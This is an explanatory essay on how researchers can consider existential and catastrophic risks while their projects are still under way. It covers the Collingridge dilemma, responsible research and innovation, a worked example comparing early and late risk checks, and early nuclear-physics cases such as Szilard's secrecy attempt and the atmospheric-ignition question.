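# Making researchers aware of existential risks while their research is under way

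## What it means to consider existential risk during research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual examples of technologies that could cause such an outcome, and all three come from research. Scientists, funders and scholars of science policy have proposed ways for researchers to think about the worst outcomes of a project while it is running and they can still change it. Most of these proposals belong to a wider effort to make research responsive to its social effects, and few mention extinction.

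### Four points at which a group could find out

A university group might want to develop a new method for altering viruses in order to make better vaccines. The same method might help someone else make a virus that spreads more easily and kills more people. Specialists call this dual-use research, meaning research done for a beneficial purpose that others could use to cause serious harm. How much the group can do about the danger depends heavily on when its members notice it.

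If researchers notice the risk while writing the grant proposal, they can still change nearly everything about the project. With some rewriting, they can choose a harmless virus to work on, aim for a version of the method that works only on weakened strains, budget for a biosecurity adviser, or pick another question altogether.

Eighteen months into a project, a research group may have spent much of its money on equipment and salaries, and a doctoral student may have written half a thesis. The group can still drop the riskiest experiment, switch strains, limit who holds the data, or stop the project. Whether it does any of this depends partly on who noticed the risk. The principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs the group, usually sets its direction. As Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, a student who cares about wider effects may work for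 an investigator who does not want to discuss them.

By the time the paper is ready, several people know how to carry out the method and cannot unlearn it. This creates an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The group's remaining choices are mostly about disclosure, such as whether to publish in full, leave out steps, delay, or brief the health authorities first.

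Once other laboratories adopt the method, the group loses most of its control over it. Its members can still give warnings, advise a regulator and help develop tests or treatments, but they cannot withdraw the method.

### Existential risk, global catastrophe and laboratory safety

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave an early and influential definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would meet the second condition, even with billions of people alive. Bostrom wrote that a world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

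A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death and damage on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Proposed thresholds vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population. The second would now mean more than 800 million deaths, about eighty times the number in the first.

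The US Congress wrote both terms into law in 2022. The US Code (GovInfo) limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction, which excludes permanent tyranny. Global catastrophic risk covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization", as Pielke (2024) quotes the act in *Global Existential Risks*. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers replacing "human species" in the definition with intelligent and sentient life on Earth, but finds that this fails too, since people might flourish on other planets after Earth had become uninhabitable.

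For the virus group, these disputes make little practical difference. A pathogen that could kill everybody is an existential risk under any of the definitions, and halfway through a project nobody could say with confidence whether an engineered epidemic would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it. The same changes to the project would guard against both. The choice of definition matters more in fields where the worst outcome leaves people alive but without control over their future.

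Laboratory safety measures such as protective clothing, sealed cabinets and training protect the staff and, where the organisms are dangerous, the neighbourhood. A group could follow every safety rule and still publish a method that a hostile government then uses. Sundaram suspects that many scientists think of risk only in terms of their own and their labmates' safety, and that some may never have heard of existential risk. This is an informed guess, but it fits how universities train people to handle hazards.

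Research ethics review has a similarly narrow purpose. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) checks research on human subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the board weighs the risks to those subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the resulting knowledge, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". So even if the virus group ran a small trial on volunteers, the board would review the volunteers' safety but not the later uses of the method. An IRB would not normally review work on cells or equations alone.

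SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that review boards also identify and reduce risks to living people who are not subjects but whom the research may harm. This would help a volunteer's family, for example, but it would do little for people whom a stranger harms ten years later with a published technique, and nothing for generations not yet born.

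### Reflection during the work and assessment afterwards

Anticipatory reflection means that researchers consider, during a project, what their work could lead to and whether to change it. After-the-fact assessment is a formal evaluation of risk done once a method, result or product exists.

| | Anticipatory reflection | After-the-fact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | While the project runs, ideally from the proposal onwards | Once there is a method, result or product to examine |
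| Who does the thinking | The researchers, sometimes with an ethicist or social scientist beside them | Often reviewers, regulators or a specialist panel |
| What they know | Little about the final result, a good deal about the options inside the project | What the result is and how well it works, though often not who will use it |
| What they can still change | The question, design, materials and safeguards, and whether to go on | Disclosure, access, conditions of use and later projects |
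| Output | A changed plan, or a considered decision to leave it alone, often with no document | A written finding, or a decision to approve, restrict or refuse |

A careful project would include both reflection at the start and later review. The finished method still needs testing even if the group considered the risks early, and by the time a regulator rules on the method, it is too late for the group to choose a safer virus.

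The last row of the table makes it hard to tell whether reflection works. An assessment leaves a report, but when a group drops an experiment after a conversation over lunch, an outsider may find no trace of the decision. Impact statements, in which researchers describe the possible effects of their own work, are much easier to count, but they can belong to either column. A group might draft one with the proposal and change its plans as a result, or write one the night before a conference deadline, after every experiment is finished.

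Researchers experience a shock when they first learn of a grave risk after the result exists, or when outsiders raise it. The word refers more to timing than to emotion. If the virus group had considered misuse and wrongly judged it unlikely, its members would have made a mistake, perhaps a terrible one, but it would not have been a shock in this sense because they had already thought of the possibility. Preventing shocks also achieves less than preventing harm, because researchers can see a danger clearly and still carry on.

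Some research programmes have their own names for this activity. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European neuroscience programme, used "researcher awareness" for its work on helping scientists reflect on the implications of their research. Social scientists who work inside laboratories use "midstream modulation" to mean small adjustments to research decisions after a project has its funding and before anyone uses the results.

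### The Collingridge dilemma, and why foresight is not forecasting

The drawback of noticing risks early is that people know least about a technology's effects when it is easiest to change. By the time they understand the effects, industries, investments and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The virus group can change anything about its project when it writes the proposal, but it does not yet know whether the method will work. Five years later, it may know exactly what the method can do but have no say in who uses it.

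Collingridge favoured small, reversible steps so that people could learn from their errors without doing much harm. The case for early reflection begins with the limits of this approach, because nobody would be left to learn from an error that caused extinction.

One response to the dilemma is to predict better. Forecasting estimates how likely an outcome is, and Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, compares it to taking an umbrella after reading that rain is probable. Mainstream risk assessment relies mostly on forecasting. Urueña sees two problems with relying on it for new technologies. The uncertainties are often too large to reduce to a usable estimate, and forecasters usually assume that present social and political arrangements will continue.

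Foresight explores several plausible futures without claiming to know which will happen. A forecaster might ask the virus group for the probability that somebody misuses its method within ten years. In a foresight exercise, the group might instead describe four futures: vaccine makers adopt the method, a military programme copies it, a careless laboratory releases an altered strain, or nobody takes any interest. For each future, the group would then ask what it would wish it had done differently.

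Urueña breaks any exercise of this kind into four steps. First, people construct a picture of a future. Second, they take up an attitude towards it, such as treating it as a prediction, a target to reach or avoid, one possibility among several, or evidence of what its makers take for granted. Third, they draw information from it, and fourth, they act on that information. If the virus group stops after the third step, its experiments go ahead as planned.

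In a later article, *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), Urueña describes anticipation as a way of addressing the Collingridge dilemma rather than solving it. This modest claim seems right, and existential risk adds further problems. A set of plausible futures comes without a ranking, so a group that has imagined ten of them still has to decide which deserves an expensive safeguard. Urueña also explains that practitioners use plausibility partly to limit speculation, and sensible people may discard a route to extinction in the first round because it seems far-fetched. Yet a route with a one in ten thousand chance of killing everyone might be the most important item on the list.

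### From technology assessment to responsible research and innovation

Systematic attempts to think ahead about technology date from the mid-1960s, when technology assessment began in the United States. Experts outside the laboratory estimated a technology's likely effects, weighed the drawbacks against the benefits and passed their findings to policymakers. According to Urueña, critics soon faulted the approach for leaving out citizens and their values, and for requiring experts to know more about the future than they could. Dutch practitioners responded in the mid-1980s with constructive technology assessment, which used discussion of a technology's possible effects to shape its design.

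In the 1990s, the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, had ethical, legal and social studies attached to it, in which scholars examined questions such as genetic privacy while the sequencing was going on. In the early 2000s, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, which would make this kind of work part of the research from the outset. Anticipatory governance grew out of their proposal from about 2008. It combines foresight with public engagement and close collaboration between natural and social scientists. The US National Science Foundation funded one of its main centres, at Arizona State University, to study nanotechnology. Officials also supported this work because, after the earlier disputes over genomics, they worried about how the public would receive nanotechnology.

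Over these four decades, the thinking moved into the laboratory and shifted from finished technologies to those still in development. Responsible research and innovation (RRI), a policy approach that builds anticipation, reflection, public engagement and response into research, continues this shift. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defining Responsible Research and Innovation* links the term to the European Commission's research funding, from 2010 onwards and then through the Horizon 2020 programme.

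In Britain the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, or EPSRC, a public funder, arranged the approach in four steps with the initials AREA:

- **Anticipate.** Researchers describe and analyse the effects that might arise, intended or otherwise. EPSRC's guidance is explicit that they should "not seek to predict".
- **Reflect.** They examine their purposes and motives, along with their assumptions and the limits of what they know.
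- **Engage.** They open these questions to debate with other people, including the public.
- **Act.** They use what they have learned to influence the direction of the research itself.

According to the University of Manchester's *Responsible Research & Innovation and AREA*, a group can take up the steps after a project has started, but they are most valuable at the planning stage. EPSRC gives researchers considerable freedom in how they apply the steps, and accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. That is reasonable for most research, but it also gives groups doing early, speculative work an excuse to skip detailed consideration when changing direction would be easiest.

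### Ordinary effects and existential ones

The designers of RRI had social and ethical effects in general in mind. EPSRC gives economic, social and environmental impacts as its examples. *Responsible innovation*, from its parent body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), refers to unintended consequences, ethical dilemmas and social transformations. Neither organisation's description mentions extinction or global catastrophe. The four steps don't exclude these subjects, since "intended or otherwise" is broad enough to include them, but a researcher could follow the guidance conscientiously without thinking about them.

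The aims sometimes conflict. UKRI wants responsible innovation to reduce barriers to the adoption and spread of new research, but a group that had found a catastrophic use for its method might want the method to spread slowly or not at all. The third step, engagement, has the same difficulty. Open debate about a technology's possible effects on jobs or privacy is mostly harmless, but discussing openly how to turn a vaccine technique into a weapon could be an information hazard, so the group would have to choose its audience carefully.

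Practice has also been narrower than theory. For the 2023 article, Urueña examined 17 anticipatory exercises and found a strong tendency to treat anticipation as exploring impacts. Only five explicitly questioned the social and political purposes of the research. The focus on impacts is mildly encouraging for existential risk, because extinction is an impact and participants could consider it with the others. It is less encouraging that so few exercises questioned the purpose of the research, because when the danger is grave enough, the useful question may be whether to do the project at all.

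The case for using RRI against existential risk therefore needs its own evidence. A workshop that gets a virology group to think harder about patient privacy meets the aims of RRI. Researchers would have to test whether the same workshop would also get that group to consider an epidemic that kills everyone, and to change an experiment because of it.

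## The case for early reflection and the objections to it

The case for asking researchers to think about existential risk while they can still change their work rests on four premises:

1. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody who could learn from it and do better next time.
2. The options for changing a project close as money, careers and rival groups commit to it.
3. Researchers often see what their work could make possible before anybody else does.
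4. Researchers who know about a danger change what they do.

If all four claims are true, early reflection should prevent some catastrophes that a later review would miss or catch too late. But if people could learn from a first catastrophe, society could wait for an accident and then regulate, as it has with many technologies. And if researchers ignored what they knew, making them aware of a danger would not prevent any catastrophes.

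### How well the premises hold

Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. A permanent tyranny might leave many people who understood the mistake but could not correct it. Markets offer little protection either. As Sundaram points out, even the best-funded insurer could not pay out after human extinction, so rising premiums will not drive scientists away from the most dangerous work.

Smaller accidents can still teach people something before an existential catastrophe. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, expects that the public would accept very harsh precautions after a few cities had been destroyed, but warns that the will to act may never appear if a danger gives no such warning. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, question the idea of a single fatal event. They argue that hazards cause damage by interacting with each other, with weaknesses in society and with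 people's responses. They would ask how much a hazard raises the overall likelihood of extinction, rather than whether it could kill everyone by itself. This is probably a better question for a research group, which can rarely trace how its own work could lead to extinction. Their argument also weakens the premise slightly, because a chain of smaller failures gives people some chance to learn along the way.

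The premise about closing options is mostly true. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it.

The image fits knowledge better than it fits the use of knowledge. The United States used weather modification during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and according to Cremer and Kemp it seems to have curtailed further research. So governments can sometimes stop a technology after it has reached the battlefield, and late review is worthwhile even though fewer options remain by then.

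The claim that researchers see dangers first is less well supported. A research group sees its own data before any regulator does, but it may not recognise what the data mean for the outside world. Sundaram notes that in pathogen research, people from other fields, such as biosecurity and epidemiology, have usually been the ones to raise safety and security issues.

Each member of a project may also know only part of it. *Who ought to look towards the horizon?* (Politi, 2024) studies a Norwegian cancer project in which clinicians collected cells from patients, molecular biologists tested drug combinations on the cells, and biostatisticians modelled the results. In a project organised like this, people who work on only one part might not see a danger that comes from combining the parts. Politi asks whether every member needs the same duty to reflect, or whether a group can divide that duty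 as it divides others. Dividing it saves time, but somebody in the group still has to understand the whole project.

Awareness does not always lead to action. Philosophers commonly say that a responsible agent must know enough, be free to act, and intend to do the right thing. Awareness meets only the first condition. A doctoral student may understand the danger but have no power over the experiment. A whole group can be in a similar position. Politi describes the philosopher Collins's distinction between a collective, which has a procedure for making group decisions that can take moral considerations into account, and a coalition, whose members share a goal but have no such procedure. A laboratory where everybody worries privately and nobody can put the worry on an agenda is closer to a coalition.

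Awareness of a risk can also lead people to increase it. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, saw the danger, and later joined Albert Einstein in warning President Roosevelt. The US government responded by racing to build the bomb. Awareness may also have sped up the race in artificial intelligence, since some of the leading companies were founded by people who feared the technology.

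The argument therefore depends mainly on the last two premises. Both are claims about how researchers behave, and they are probably true in some fields and laboratories and false in others.

### Whether anyone knows enough early on

The Collingridge dilemma is the oldest objection to early reflection. Some critics, including the philosopher Martin Carrier, go further. Carrier argues that science can reshape the world in ways nobody expects, so researchers cannot meet a policy requirement to anticipate its effects. Politi replies, much as advocates of foresight do, that researchers can still imagine desirable futures and steer their work towards them, even if they cannot know the future.

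This reply works better for pursuing a positive change than for preventing harm. Politi distinguishes between the two: taking care not to leave broken glass in a park prevents harm, while petitioning for recycling bins there is an attempt at positive change. Politi places responsible research and innovation in the second category, partly because committees and professional codes already exist to prevent harm. Thinking about existential risk belongs in the first category, and the existing committees do little about it, as the rules for American review boards show. A group can work towards a future it likes without knowing much about the alternatives, but to avoid a rare disaster it needs some idea of where the disaster might come from.

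Bostrom accepts that steering would make little sense unless the balls in the urn had different textures that gave some clue to their colour. Some technologies do give such clues. Laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, could let countries make weapons material with less energy and smaller factories, and the danger is clear without a detailed forecast. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies will turn out to be riskier. They are probably right about many fields. A mathematician working on an abstract theorem may have no clue to its risks, but a group that plans to make a virus spread more easily has a strong one.

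### Early and late checks: an invented example

A hypothetical example shows when a weak early check is worth having. Suppose that one research project in 1,000 is dangerous. An early check, made at the proposal stage, catches 30% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Researchers manage to redirect 90% of the dangerous projects it catches. A late check, made when the result exists, catches 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags only 1% of the safe ones, but by then researchers can redirect only 40% of the dangerous projects it catches.

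The early check alone averts 27% of the dangers (0.30 × 0.90), and the late check alone averts 36% (0.90 × 0.40). A funder who could afford only one check should therefore choose the late one. Even if early redirection never failed, the early check would avert only 30%.

The early check works much better as an addition to the late one. It leaves 73% of the dangers in place, and if the two checks err independently, the late check averts 36% of those, or about 26% of the original total, which brings the combined share averted to 53%. This result depends little on independence, since the two together would still avert about 52% if the late check would have caught every danger that the early check catches.

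False alarms are the main drawback of the early check. Among a million projects, 1,000 would be dangerous. The early check would catch 300 of them and wrongly flag 99,900 safe projects, or about 333 false alarms for each true one. The late check would raise about 11 false alarms for each true one. Adding the early check to the late one would avert about 173 more dangers, with roughly 580 false alarms for each.

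Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a project is flagged. If the group spends an afternoon discussing the project and perhaps chooses a different strain of virus, preventing a catastrophe is well worth 580 false alarms. If every flag stopped a project, the early check would shut down a tenth of all safe research, including work on vaccines and treatments. A check this inaccurate should therefore lead to a discussion, but should not be enough to stop a project by itself.

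The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| What changes | Late check alone averts | Both checks avert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 53% |
| Early redirection works only 10% of the time | 36% | 38% |
| Late redirection works only 10% of the time | 9% | 34% |
| The early check reassures late reviewers, who then catch only 50% of dangers | 36% | 42% |

If researchers notice a danger but rarely act on it, the early check adds only two percentage points. That gain would disappear if late reviewers, trusting that somebody had already looked, caught 85% of the dangers instead of 90%. Early reflection matters most when redirecting the research late hardly ever works, for instance because other laboratories have already copied the method.

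Nobody can measure the true rates for existential risks directly, because no existential catastrophe has happened. Researchers can study how often people notice lesser dangers and change their plans, but must then assume that people would respond similarly to the risk of extinction.

### Treating an "if" as a "then"

When people know little about the future, they may also start to treat a guess as a fact. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised nanotechnology ethics for this. For example, a writer asks whether, if a treatment could let people live indefinitely, withholding it would amount to murder. This is a legitimate question, but the writer then drops the "if" and treats anyone who doubts the research as complicit in murder today.

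Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. He contrasts speculation about such futures with the debate on global warming, in which the public and politicians first became convinced, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, that the trend was real or highly plausible. They then looked for ways to slow it instead of calling for an ethics of life under water.

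One argument Nordmann criticized was Nick Bostrom's about artificial intelligence. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that not knowing whether something is impossible is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously, and compared Bostrom's reasoning to creationists' demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or teach creationism beside it.

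The logical point is sound, but the example is now a poor one. AI has advanced so quickly since 2007 that governments now discuss the possibility of losing control of it. AI researchers who waited until human-level AI looked credible would have lost well over a decade of time to think about it.

One reply to Nordmann uses ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. A sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve attention even when it is unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen because the loss would be so great. If ethicists considered only present or probable problems, scientists would have no ethical guidance during the years when they could most easily change direction. Somebody also has to think about a strange possibility for a while to find out how unlikely it is.

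Applied without limit, however, this reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. Cremer and Kemp describe a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it makes the trade look excellent. Extinction can dominate a calculation in the same way because so much value is at stake. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold of plausibility below which nobody needs to act. This would protect researchers' time, though a threshold set by intuition could exclude a real danger that sounds like science fiction.

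A research group can meet much of Nordmann's objection by concentrating on the "if", meaning the present conditions that determine whether an imagined future could come about. Nordmann complains that speculative ethicists skip over these conditions, but researchers in the middle of a project control some of them. The virus group can ask which of next month's experiments might make the virus spread more easily, what result would show that this had happened, and whether it could answer the scientific question equally well with a weakened strain. It can do this without debating how society should live after an engineered pandemic.

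### If someone else will do it anyway

A member of the virus group might accept all this and still object that a rival laboratory will publish the same method in two years. If so, giving up the project would damage its members' careers without protecting anyone.

Bostrom replies that even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, their timing and order still matter. Protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones they guard against, and if that is impossible, the gap between them should be short. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. On this view, the virus group might put off its most worrying experiment and work on detecting outbreaks instead. If the rival published two years later, health authorities would have had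 two more years to prepare.

Delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time, and it does not solve a problem in which defence remains much harder than attack, as Bostrom acknowledges.

Cremer and Kemp reject the assumption that technological development is inevitable. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before finding practical uses for them. Early factory owners adopted steam engines even though water mills were more reliable and efficient, because they could put the engines in cities, where many people were desperate for work. These examples suggest that usefulness alone does not determine how technologies develop. Cremer and Kemp also ask why adjusting how fast many linked technologies develop around the world should be easier than banning the worst of them.

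The excuse that others would do the work anyway is stronger for a group with close competitors. A group five years ahead of everyone else has great influence over when a method appears, while one of ten groups competing for the same result has little. The belief can also be self-fulfilling. If all ten groups continue because each expects the other nine to, the method appears no later, even though every group might have preferred to stop.

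### Warnings that spread the danger

To persuade others to stop, researchers usually have to explain why, and the explanation may be dangerous. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard discovers this and wants other physicists to stop publishing related work. Few of them will listen unless he tells them the reason, but then more people will know how to make the bomb.

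In Bostrom's story, a government ban on nuclear physics would not keep the secret for long either. Doctoral students who had lost their field would guess at the reason for the ban. Some would work it out, and some of those would tell colleagues to impress them. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently.

Early reflection could create the same kind of information hazard on a smaller scale. A workshop that asked 200 virologists to imagine the worst uses of their methods might produce a list useful to a terrorist. Researchers can reduce this risk by limiting the detail they share. They can tell a funder that a line of work might make a virus spread more easily without listing the mutations, and describe the technical steps only to a biosecurity adviser. Some warnings can also be public, as when scientists warned about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from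 mirror-image versions of natural molecules, before anyone could make it.

An early conversation is generally safer. At the proposal stage, the virus group has no working method to leak, and only a few people know about the plan. By publication, the group has tested instructions. This advantage disappears if the idea itself is the dangerous part, as in Bostrom's story.

### When one group can act for everyone

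In the same story, someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret, believing that the benefits outweigh the risks. One person's judgement then decides the matter for the whole world. This is an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take an action that affects everybody, the most optimistic group tends to decide, and that group is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

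Suppose that 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If early reflection halved each laboratory's chance of error, that chance would still be about 40%.

So careful reflection by each group on its own may not be enough. If all 20 groups agreed to publish only with majority support, the chance of a mistaken release would fall almost to zero under the same assumptions. Real laboratories share training, incentives and blind spots, so their errors are not independent and a majority could be wrong. Even so, a group that disagrees with most of its well-informed peers about a danger has a good reason to wait.

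This advice conflicts with the need for discretion. The virus group cannot consult 19 other laboratories without telling them what it has found. The best compromise is probably to consult a few trusted outsiders, including at least one with no stake in the result. The same caution applies to warnings, because a researcher who is sure the public must know can also release too much on their own judgement.

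### Who should decide

Consulting other experts still leaves the decision with experts. Cremer and Kemp argue that this is unfair to everyone else who would bear the risk and likely to produce worse decisions. They cite theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers were more accurate than less diverse groups, even when the diverse groups' members were less accurate individually. They also point to the public's record of caution. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping policies to cut emissions, and some commentators complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

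Cremer and Kemp are particularly worried about response risk, the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. Leaders could use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything, and governments have often used security threats to justify emergency powers and then kept them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it became part of the basis for a large surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity.

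Definitions of existential risk also depend on values. Under some influential definitions, a civilisation that lived well for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, because it would never reach its full potential. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this strange. A research group that accepted such a definition without noticing might conclude that stopping dangerous work was an existential risk.

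These are good reasons for the public to have a say over which risks are acceptable, but they do not make early reflection by researchers unnecessary. Models of problem-solving are weak evidence of how well a citizens' panel would judge a half-finished virology experiment, and no panel could review every project. The public or its representatives could set general limits, for example on experiments that make pathogens spread more easily, and leave researchers to notice when their work approaches one. Researchers would have a duty to report the danger because they would have no right to accept it on everyone's behalf.

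### The cost to present problems

Attention to extinction could also divert time and money from people whom technology is already harming. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's criticism to artificial intelligence. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims and a habit of describing AI in human terms. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

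According to Bareis and colleagues, these ideas are already influencing policy. In a 2023 speech to the European Parliament, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. California legislators proposed a bill that would have required companies to test advanced models and made them legally liable, but the governor rejected it. Critics complained that such bills drew the debate towards speculative threats and away from present ones, such as AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups.

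The review gives good reason to demand better arguments about extinction. It is much weaker evidence that talk of extinction displaces other concerns, because the contents of 81 papers cannot show what politicians or researchers would otherwise have focused on. Testing that would require comparing budgets over time, or running an experiment in which only some people read about extinction. Concern about one danger could reduce concern about another, but it could also make people more worried about the technology in general. The safety tests in the Californian bill might have helped with both kinds of danger.

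Within a research project, the conflict is real but usually small. If the virus group has one afternoon a year for wider questions, an hour on pandemics leaves an hour less for patients' privacy. A sensible group would divide the time according to the risks of its own work. Most projects have no plausible route to a global catastrophe. Their members could establish this in a few minutes, then move on to problems their work is more likely to cause.

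### Outside control or research culture

Even researchers who overcome these difficulties can restrain only themselves, so Bostrom looks mainly to outside control. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including in a few cases a wish to destroy. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, so the term includes events well short of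 extinction.

Bostrom calls greater caution and more risk assessment a "weak and limited strategy". How weak it is depends on the type of danger. If a technology lets any individual cause mass destruction, one laboratory's restraint hardly matters once others know the technique. Caution also helps little if powerful states gain from striking first, or if millions of people each profit from small actions that together cause disaster. It could help with a hidden danger, such as an experiment that goes wrong, provided that careless groups do not later do the same work. Risk assessment reduces the danger only if it leads somebody to take another measure.

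Bostrom's general solution is much more effective policing together with strong global governance. In an extreme version, everybody would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and computers would alert officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Bostrom does not recommend the system outright. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such control would outweigh the dangers, which include despotism.

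Cremer and Kemp think that even a hypothetical proposal for mass surveillance could help an aspiring autocrat. They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also argue that the military organisations, states and technology companies that would control the cameras often create the hazards themselves.

Sundaram objects to the idea that scientists must be either left alone or controlled from above. She uses "governance" broadly, to include everything that shapes and steers a technology, such as training, professional norms, funding and the way a laboratory is run. One of her examples is amateur biology, which she found to be less lawless than outsiders often imagine when they picture somebody engineering a pathogen in a garage. In interviews, she learned that many community laboratories had codes of ethics, screened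 new members and required people to work in pairs or groups. These practices make it easier for somebody to notice a worrying experiment and ask about it.

To strengthen this culture, Sundaram proposes compulsory modules on existential risk, adapted to each science. Universities would support junior researchers whose supervisors do not want to discuss the subject, and professional societies would extend their codes beyond matters such as plagiarism and consent. Collective statements would help established scientists who worry in private but feel uneasy about speaking alone.

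Self-governance has weaknesses. Scientists tend to define a problem in terms they know how to handle. When molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms, they left biological warfare off the agenda. Sundaram's interviews also concern everyday safety and security. The people most likely to misuse biology are unlikely to join a laboratory that screens its members, and Sundaram accepts that some amateurs work entirely alone.

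Research culture can reduce the number of hazardous methods that well-meaning scientists develop, and it can delay others, but some outside control is necessary to stop a determined attacker from using a method that already exists. Outside control works less well while a method is still being developed. A guard watching the virus group on camera would see people moving small amounts of liquid between tubes, and would need a virologist to explain which experiment was dangerous. At that stage, the group's own members may be the only virologists who know enough about the method.

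## Historical cases in physics, biology and chemistry

Scientists have recognised catastrophic dangers at every stage of research, from first idea to finished result. Some of the best-documented cases come from nuclear physics, where a few people foresaw the danger years before anyone could build a bomb.

### The attempt to keep the chain reaction secret

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. In January 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each realised that a chain reaction might be possible. As Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Szilard then tried to persuade Fermi and Joliot-Curie not to publish.

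Fermi and Szilard both believed that they were being conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, as scientists usually do with a dramatic and unproven result, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would happen and taking precautions. In March 1939 they met the physicist Edward Teller in New York to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision not to. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had not agreed to withhold its results, and published them in March and April. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office soon started a project.

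Szilard had noticed the danger as early as anyone could, but by 1939 he could hope to influence only publication, and secrecy required every capable group to stay silent. The secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. Three people had the idea within a week of the news about fission, so others would probably have had it soon.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942, Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley, California, to discuss how a bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. They considered whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could produce enough heat to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can in principle react and release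 energy. If the first reactions heated the surrounding air enough to cause further reactions, they might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Philip Ball's Nautilus article, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, dates the visit to Compton to July 1943, but 1942 fits better with the Berkeley meeting and Bethe's memory.

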